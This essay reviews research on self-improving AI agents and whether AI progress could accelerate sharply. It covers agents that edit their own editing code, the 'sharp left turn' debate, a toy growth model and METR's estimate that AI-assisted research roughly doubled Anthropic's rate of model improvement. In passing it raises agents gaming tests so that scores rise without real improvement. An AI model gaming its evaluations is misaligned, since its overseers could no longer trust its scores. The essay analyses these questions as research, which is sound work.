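Self-improving agents such as DGM mostly inherit code. When an edit fails, agents in other lineages may never find out and may repeat it. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should inherit short lessons about which changes helped and which did harm.

After testing an edit, the system records a brief description, such as "add retry logic for malformed JSON", and the change in score. Before the next edit, the agent receives up to five successes from other lineages as ideas to adapt and their five worst failures as warnings. Every ten rounds, a separate language model that isn't given the task reviews the records and lists kinds of change that the agents have neglected.

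Natural selection has no equivalent of the warnings. When a harmful mutation kills an embryo, the population loses one copy of that mutation, but its other members are still as likely to have it occur in them, so the same mutation may recur thousands of times across lineages. Development can make some harmful variants rarer, as in the beak example, but only after selection has changed the map from genotype to phenotype.

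Bhutani and colleagues compared MetaShare with HyperAgents, which has no shared records. Median accuracy rose from 71% to 79% at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and from 45% to 55% at assessing risks in companies' accounts. Across all the tasks they tried, MetaShare found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds. It didn't always use fewer tokens, because it made three proposals per round instead of one. In the three cases where they estimated token use, MetaShare used 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 times as many as HyperAgents.

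Ablation tests on Polyglot removed one part of the system at a time. The full system solved 45% of tasks. With shuffled failure records of the same length, it solved 38%, so the content of the warnings helped, not just the added prompt length. It solved 30% without the model that looked for neglected changes and 28% without any shared records.

Some of the gain on Polyglot came, unexpectedly, from switching language models. The model that looked for neglected changes suggested the switch, and the agents made it. When Bhutani and colleagues kept the language model fixed, the full system solved 34%, so better inheritance accounts for about 6 of the 17 points gained over the version without records. Each result is a median of only five runs. Another language model wrote the descriptions in the records, and nobody checked their accuracy.

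### Did culture cause the human jump?

The barrier between learning and genes is central to a dispute about whether human history is evidence that AI progress will suddenly accelerate. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change. Some writers on AI safety infer that an inner loop can suddenly start to improve faster than the outer loop that built it. They expect the same in AI, and use the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden rise in general ability combined with a failure of safety methods.

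In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that this inference fails because the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. A brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every genetic one, but in most animals that learning is lost at death. Human culture preserved some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In his account, brains had been improving gradually, and the jump came from this new way of passing on learning.

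AI developers never built such a bottleneck. They put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the resulting weights, instead of running billions of learning steps and deleting the result after each small change to the design. Pope adds that engineers would have no reason to build such a lopsided system, and cites the finding that MAML works almost as well without most of its inner loop. He still thinks AI could progress very quickly if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but that people should judge that possibility from evidence about AI, because it wouldn't repeat what happened to humans.

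The force of Pope's argument depends on how sure we are that his explanation is right. Suppose you think it equally likely that learning systems generally tend to jump in ability and that they don't. If the bottleneck guaranteed that humans would jump either way, the human jump is no evidence for a general tendency. But if you think the bottleneck alone had only a 70% chance of producing the jump, and a general tendency would have made it certain, the jump should raise your confidence in the tendency from 50% to 59%.

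Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble what humans did. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who find better ways to teach others, and AI systems that seek out new data are like people who create culture. He also thinks Pope demands too close a match, since almost any two historical cases have different causes and we still learn about one from the other. He says that if humans had developed civilisation gradually over millions of years, people would surely expect slower progress from AI.

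Pope answered that a forecaster should work out what caused each outcome and transfer only what the two cases share, rather than rely on their overall similarity. He found that this yields only obvious lessons, such as that longer training with a better method leads to more progress. He couldn't say what Mowshowitz's world without a jump would imply for AI, because it would contradict so much of what Pope believes about learning. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read some of Pope's claims too broadly, but still thought the human case was evidence.

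Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, instead treated each company's training run as an inner loop and the whole field as the outer loop, in which groups copy whatever does best on benchmarks. In this comparison, the outer loop does far less optimisation than the inner loops, as in human evolution. Pope replied that a jump like the human one would require a developer to suddenly gain between 100,000 and a billion times more computing power than anyone had before. Byrnes thought this missed his point, because a better algorithm or a new ability to learn independently could produce a big jump without that increase.

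Pope and Byrnes can both be right, since Pope is defending a claim about what caused the human jump and Byrnes is concerned with jumps from any cause. Inheritance in the field as a whole fits Pope's view, because the code, results and weights from a training run survive after it ends, and the next group doesn't have to rediscover them. Byrnes's better algorithm could still produce a sudden gain, but we could learn little from the history of human culture about how likely that is.

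A third reply is that culture mattered, but perhaps not for the reason Pope gives. Long before humans, animals could pass things to their offspring other than through genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the nerve cells fire both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another make it, which suggests a substantial capacity for imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, the opening of a channel for doing so can't explain the jump. The proposed alternative is that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which practices spread, varied and competed among human brains.

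This alternative makes a sudden change easier to explain. Suppose everyone who knows how to make fire teaches an average of 0.9 others before dying. If 100 people know how, only about 12 do after 20 generations. If each teaches 1.1 others instead, the number grows to about 670. A small improvement in teaching decides whether the practice dies out or spreads, although no one's brain has changed much.

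One commenter defended Pope by pointing out that beavers don't improve on their parents' dams, and that imitation conveys how to do something without explaining why it works. Pope's argument can still hold if he places the bottleneck in building on earlier learning rather than in transmitting any of it. But this version is harder to apply to AI, because a developer may save every file and still not know whether the next system can build on what was saved.

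### Long reasoning and agent memory

Pope was writing when language models learned almost everything during training. The third reply had already pointed out a gap in his case. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and then started a new conversation, the model had the same weights but had lost what it learned from the explanation.

This loss has grown since 2024 because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. A model may spend 50,000 tokens on a software bug and reject several wrong explanations before it finds the right one. Unless someone saves the transcript, this reasoning is lost when the session ends. If users ran 10 million such sessions a day, the models would produce 15 trillion tokens of reasoning in a month, about as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. Much of it would be repetitive or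 wrong, but the inner loop no longer looks negligible compared with the outer one.

Developers have found ways to keep some of what a model learns in a session. Agents can save notes for later sessions, as in MetaShare. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, developers also reward reasoning that leads to a correct result, which changes the weights that every later copy inherits. In his answer to Mowshowitz, Pope described a similar cycle in which a model produces many outputs, a scorer picks the best and the next model trains on them. He expects this cycle to go far in chess and mathematical proof but to stall in most other fields, because the scores there eventually stop matching real quality.

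Pope's premise that AI has no such bottleneck is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. But that doesn't make a jump on the human scale likely, because developers are already recovering part of what their models learn in use and may remove the bottleneck in small steps. The measured benefits are also modest so far. MetaShare found its best agent at most 2.9 times sooner, which is far below Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

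A larger effect would require lessons that improve as they pass from agent to agent. MetaShare stores at most 100 records, and its rules for choosing among them never change, which limits how much it can accumulate. Its records can also be wrong, and Bhutani and colleagues warn that sharing between lineages spreads errors as easily as improvements. A false warning could keep every agent from trying the change it most needs.

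## Testing which differences matter for acceleration

MetaShare caps its records, and most of the other systems, living and artificial, have limits too. Some limits would stop progress from accelerating, while others would only make it slower. A small model helps to distinguish the two kinds.

### A model of rising adaptability

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any lineage or machine. Write a for adaptability, the expected improvement after a fixed amount of search. In each round of the outer loop, a changes by:

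s·a^φ − λ·a

The first term is the gain from selecting on adaptability, which equals s when a is 1. The exponent φ determines how strongly earlier gains increase later ones. If a doubles, the gain per round is multiplied by 2^φ, which is 1.4 when φ is 0.5, 2 when φ is 1 and 2.8 when φ is 1.5. The second term is the loss, where λ is the share of adaptability lost each round, for example because recombination breaks up a useful set of genes.

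The table shows how a changes from a starting value of 1 when s is 0.10, assuming continuous change rather than one jump per round.

| φ | λ | What happens to a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Grows by 8% per round and doubles about every 8.7 rounds |
| 1 | 0.12 | Shrinks by 2% per round and halves about every 35 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0 | Reaches 36 after 100 rounds, while its growth falls from 10% per round to 1.7% |
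| 0.5 | 0.02 | Reaches about 12 after 100 rounds and levels off at 25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | Reaches 4 after 10 rounds and 16 after 15, and would become infinite at round 20 |

Since a is the improvement that a fixed amount of search produces, performance accelerates as long as a rises. When a levels off at 25, progress continues at 25 times its original pace but no longer accelerates. In the third case, performance keeps accelerating, although each round adds a smaller percentage to a. The last case can't happen in full, because a shortage of something the model leaves out, such as energy, would limit growth before round 20.

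The effect of losses depends on φ. When φ is 1, a grows only if s is larger than λ. When φ is 0.5, the loss sets the level at which a stops rising, so halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises that level from 25 to 100. When φ is 1.5, whether a grows also depends on its starting value. With λ at 0.12, a shrinks if it starts at 1 and grows at an accelerating rate if it starts at 2.

### What each difference changes

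A round takes about 20 years in human evolution and about a second in MAML. With φ at 1 and λ at 0.02, a would double in about 174 years in human evolution and about 9 seconds in MAML, but the two curves would have the same shape. Round length affects the shape only if it changes along the way. Suppose round length halves whenever a doubles, with φ at 0.5 and no loss. The percentage growth per round still falls, but the rounds shorten so quickly that a would become infinite in the time taken by 20 rounds of the original length.

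Rounds can't shorten indefinitely if each one includes a step with a minimum length. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this limit into a model of AI research. An improvement in AI speeds up research only after a delay, because a laboratory has to train, test and deploy the improved system first. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, R, as the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. However much research a laboratory does, a gain can grow by a factor of at most R per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months.

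If the delay is negligible and both of Burtsev's rates stay constant, R is above 1 exactly when φ is above 1. In his model, more researchers or computing power speed up progress without changing R, because they increase the feedback but also use up the easier discoveries sooner. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether R is above or below 1.

The value of s depends on what the outer loop selects for. HGM, which scores agents by their descendants, should have a higher s than SICA, which scores them by present performance. Suppose selecting on present performance captures only a fifth of the possible gain in adaptability. Then s falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and a doesn't grow when φ = 1 and λ = 0.02. Second-order selection in nature has the same problem, since its effect on s is usually small.

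Inheritance determines λ. A loss occurs when recombination separates a mutator from its beneficial mutation, or when an agent forgets a lesson at the end of a session. In these terms, Pope's argument about culture is that humans suddenly reduced a very large λ, and that AI developers never had a λ that large. Reducing λ can turn decline into growth or raise the level at which growth stops, but it doesn't change φ.

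Sharing between lineages can sustain progress that no lineage could sustain alone. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.6 for itself and 0.5 for the other. Neither could sustain its own progress, since 0.6 is below 1, but if both start with the same gain, each laboratory's gain grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. Burtsev concludes that AI research as a whole could amplify its own progress even if no single laboratory could. If so, a study of one laboratory might miss the effect.

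The outer goal can limit how far a can rise. Once every agent passes every test, better agents score no higher than worse ones, and s falls to zero. Suppose s shrinks steadily as a approaches 10. With φ at 1 and λ at 0.02, a then levels off at 8 instead of doubling every 8.7 rounds. Something similar happened in Barnett, Meister and Rainey's experiment, where selection between lineages weakened as fewer of them died out. If agents learn to game the tests, their scores may keep rising after a has stopped.

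Burtsev describes a different ceiling, the limit of what one approach to research can achieve. In his example, a technology starts at 0 and its limit is 1. At position x, further progress gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x). With a feedback strength of 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6 and is only 0.5 at 0.8. Progress therefore stops amplifying itself at 0.6, although the technology continues to improve. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of self-amplifying progress.

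Informed variation raises s because more of the proposed changes are useful. It raises φ only if the source of the proposals also improves. That source didn't improve in DiscoRL, but it might in an agent that can rewrite its own procedure for making edits.

### Bacteria improve more slowly over time

Richard Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* provide an unusually long record of adaptation. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported the populations' fitness relative to their ancestor over 50,000 generations. Average fitness rose by about 70%, with roughly half of the gain in the first 5,000 generations. A power law, which rises without limit but more and more slowly, fit the curve well. Six of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates and gained fitness somewhat faster than the others, but their gains slowed too.

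Adaptability per generation therefore fell, even in the populations that became mutators. In the model, this counts as a loss, although the bacteria kept their earlier improvements. They had already made the largest ones, and only smaller ones remained. But their environment stayed the same throughout, whereas lineages that move into new environments find new improvements to make. The experiment is therefore good evidence that progress on one fixed problem slows down, but much weaker evidence about life as a whole.

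Other microbes also tend to be less adaptable when they are fitter, a pattern that Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025) call the "rule of declining adaptability" in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*. One explanation is that a mutation that speeds up an enzyme stops helping once some other step limits the cell's growth. Another is statistical. If a mutation's effect depends more or less randomly on the other genes present, a very fit microbe already has an unusually lucky combination, so the next mutation will on average add less.

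The statistical explanation allows for more exceptions, and Sánchez-Maroto and colleagues found some. They took five strains of *E. coli*, each resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin through a different mutation in one gene, and exposed them to lethal doses of four related antibiotics. Strains that were less sensitive to begin with tended to produce resistant mutants more often, but each mutant gained less resistance. In 5 of the 20 combinations, the strain produced no resistant mutants, so the mutation that had helped it survive streptomycin left it unable to adapt to the next drug. The *topA* mutation in Lenski's flasks similarly helped the bacteria at first but limited their later adaptation.

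Raising the mutation rate is the simplest way to increase variation. In *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this speeds up adaptation. They deleted genes for DNA repair and copying to make 12 strains of *E. coli* with mutation rates about 6 to 400 times normal. They then evolved these strains and a normal one against five antibiotics for nine days, or about 70 generations. Each day they picked bacteria from the highest dose at which the population still grew well.

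Resistance generally rose faster in strains with higher mutation rates, but the strain with the highest rate often did much worse. With a drug that stops bacteria from growing, it adapted significantly more slowly than strains with lower but still high mutation rates. With the three drugs that kill bacteria, the difference was not significant. Strains with higher mutation rates also grew more slowly without any drug, probably in part because they accumulated harmful mutations.

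This supports the link between evolvability and the pace of evolution that premise 2 requires, but only up to a point. A mutation rate 100 times higher lets a lineage adapt faster, but the rate can't increase by that factor many times before the damage outweighs the benefit. The optimal mutation rate may also be lower over longer periods. Shibai and colleagues cite an experiment by Sprouffske and colleagues in which *E. coli* evolved for 3,000 generations without antibiotics, and the highest mutation rates were again not the best.

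Over still longer periods, biologists have to compare populations and species instead of running experiments. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad and colleagues used data on fossils and living organisms and found that traits with more heritable variation had diverged more between populations and, to a lesser extent, between species. Differences in evolvability that biologists can measure over a few generations therefore seem to matter over much longer periods.

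The proposed explanation doesn't involve acceleration. Environments fluctuate around a stable average, and populations with more heritable variation in a trait can follow the fluctuations more closely. For example, the best size for a fish might rise and fall from decade to decade in two lakes, at different times in each. If size is highly heritable, the fish in each lake keep up with the changes, and the two populations often differ. If size is barely heritable, both populations stay near the average. The more evolvable populations therefore move further, but back and forth around the average. The study also measured short-term evolvability, meaning the genetic variation already present, so it can't establish that evolution improved its own ability to evolve.

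### Agents that edit their own editor

DGM's coding agents rewrite their own code, but they can't change the human-written procedure that determines what they try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including itself. Better editing can therefore produce still better editing, which makes the system a fairly direct test of φ. It is also the baseline for MetaShare.

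As in DGM, an archive keeps earlier versions, and those with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents. The language model never changes. In the main experiments, people also fixed the tasks, the scoring and the way the system chose parents.

In one experiment, hyperagents worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds. They predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. During evolution the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test the agents had to write a new reward function that made it raise its body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs on tests the agents had not seen.

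| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent always the initial one | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than versions that lacked either the self-editing meta agent or the archive, so both parts contributed. But the size of the gap on paper decisions is misleading. The initial agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and scored 49%, so an agent could improve that much without learning anything about papers. The customised DGM is therefore the more informative comparison, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

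The system had no advantage in coding. Over 80 rounds, its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while DGM's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Being able to edit the procedure seems to help mainly when people haven't already written a good one for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also measured adaptability itself. Their measure, improvement@k or imp@k, is the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best agent that a given meta agent produces within k rounds. They kept the meta agent fixed during these rounds, so the result depended on how well it could already edit. Imp@k is close to Aₖ − A₀ in the notation for the two loops, but it uses the best descendant instead of the average one.

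They tested it on a task new to the agents, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The starting agents were the initial agent and agents transferred from the earlier runs on papers and robots. All scored about zero, the initial one because it again got the answer format wrong and the transferred ones because they had evolved for very different tasks. The table gives the gain after 50 rounds.

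| Meta agent | Task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.100 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so the hyperagents had learned something general about improving agents. Zhang and colleagues also transferred meta agents from the customised DGM in the same way, but these had an imp@50 of zero.

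The hyperagents had added tools for tracking their own progress. One wrote code that compared average scores over recent rounds with earlier ones. Another recorded in its notes that version 55 had 63% accuracy but rejected too many papers, version 64 was better balanced, and version 66 had fallen to 52% after an overcorrection. It planned to combine the strengths of versions 55 and 64. Such notes reduce λ because later versions don't have to rediscover what went wrong.

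So adaptability rose, at least from a very low start. To test whether it would keep rising, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the meta agents again free to edit themselves. Hyperagents that started from the transferred agents reached 0.640, which was not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by those that started from the initial agent.

The earlier result makes this look even more like levelling off. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent, and a run four times as long, with self-editing allowed, ended only 0.01 higher. Zhang and colleagues reply that improvements become harder as scores rise, so small gains near the top still matter. In a separate run, for example, the system raised the accuracy of an existing human-designed grading program on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But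 if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, then φ is low or the task has a ceiling, and either would stop acceleration from continuing.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. Zong and colleagues make the same point about self-improving agents in general. New and harder tasks should restart progress if fixed tasks are the cause, but won't help much if the meta agent has run out of useful ways to improve its editing.

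Zhang and colleagues began to loosen the outer loop by letting the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average score on the two original tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when agents started with random choice and could change the rule, and 0.532 with the rule written by people. The differences were not significant, and they give no sign that control over this part of the outer loop makes improvement faster than a good human design does.

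These experiments also didn't fix the amount of search per round. An evolved agent could call the language model more often than the initial agent did, so part of the rise in imp@50 may reflect extra computing. A better test of acceleration would give every agent the same computing budget and measure imp@50 at several points in one long run. Measuring it only before and after can show that adaptability rose, but it takes at least three measurements to tell whether the rise is speeding up or slowing down.

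### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

Hyperagents improve only the code around a language model. AI companies use models to help build the next ones, so the feedback across the industry could be much stronger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this feedback with two loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the first, earlier discoveries affect how easy new ones are to make. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

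Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.3% through the first loop and by 0.5% through the second. The total of 0.8% corresponds to a φ of 0.8, so percentage growth falls as algorithms improve. If AI becomes more useful for research and the second figure rises to 0.8%, the total is 1.1%, and percentage growth rises. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration because it would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first loop alone has had an elasticity well below 1.

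Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing to 55% of the original, and making it a hundred times more efficient cuts it to 50.5%. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Maximum efficiency also limits progress, since a process already at 50% of its maximum can at most double in efficiency.

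Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping altogether until the company trains larger models. There is evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped large models more than small ones. If algorithms generally work this way, automating research wouldn't remove the need for more chips. But large models might have benefited more because companies were building larger models and looked for algorithms that suited them.

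To estimate the feedback's current strength, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple every year, which gives research a return of 1. Past models suggest that the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithms is about 6.5. The second loop then sustains acceleration if one more ECI point increases effective research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

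Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per ECI point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points over the relevant period. Growth of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But they expect it to rise as models improve, since the effect of the most recent points may be much larger than the average over all 16.

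The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort has also grown faster than they assumed, the threshold rises. Their calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether AI research has reached the threshold.

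Less than two months later, METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published a more direct measurement. Anthropic had given METR's researchers access to internal data, unreleased models and staff between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had been improving on Anthropic's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These rates are measured per year rather than per round.

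Training compute was still growing, but METR was confident that its growth had not sped up. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research and development, though with great uncertainty. On these figures, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the extra help from AI. People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

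This is the best evidence so far that feedback has made AI progress faster, but it doesn't establish that φ is above 1. In the model, a rises for a while even when φ is 0.5, and we can't distinguish that case from stronger feedback by comparing a single earlier rate with a later one. The companies also kept adding computing power and researchers, so we can't tell from this result whether the acceleration would continue without those increases.

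The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. The newer internal models make that harder to argue. He compares METR's figure with Anthropic's recent estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The rising figures might mean that the speed-up is growing, but all three fall within METR's confidence interval, so they are weak evidence.

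Staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks showed. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. At the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, 15% per ECI point, productivity would double over five points, so the recent gains would exceed the threshold if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But the threshold applies to all research effort, including computing for experiments, and the staff were estimating only their own work.

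A bottleneck could explain how people become 12 times as productive while progress only doubles. Suppose staff work takes half of the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes the other half. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the process becomes 1.85 times faster. Doubling staff productivity to 24 times would raise this only to 1.92. If this explanation is right, the acceleration would be nearly over unless AI also reduced the waiting, for instance by choosing better experiments.

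The other explanation is that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case progress has more room to speed up as AI comes to help as much as they think. METR leans towards expecting faster progress because it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

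METR also pointed out problems with the measurement. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up this kind of narrow ability first, because a program can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. But the estimate could be too low for future years if AI takes over more of the research.
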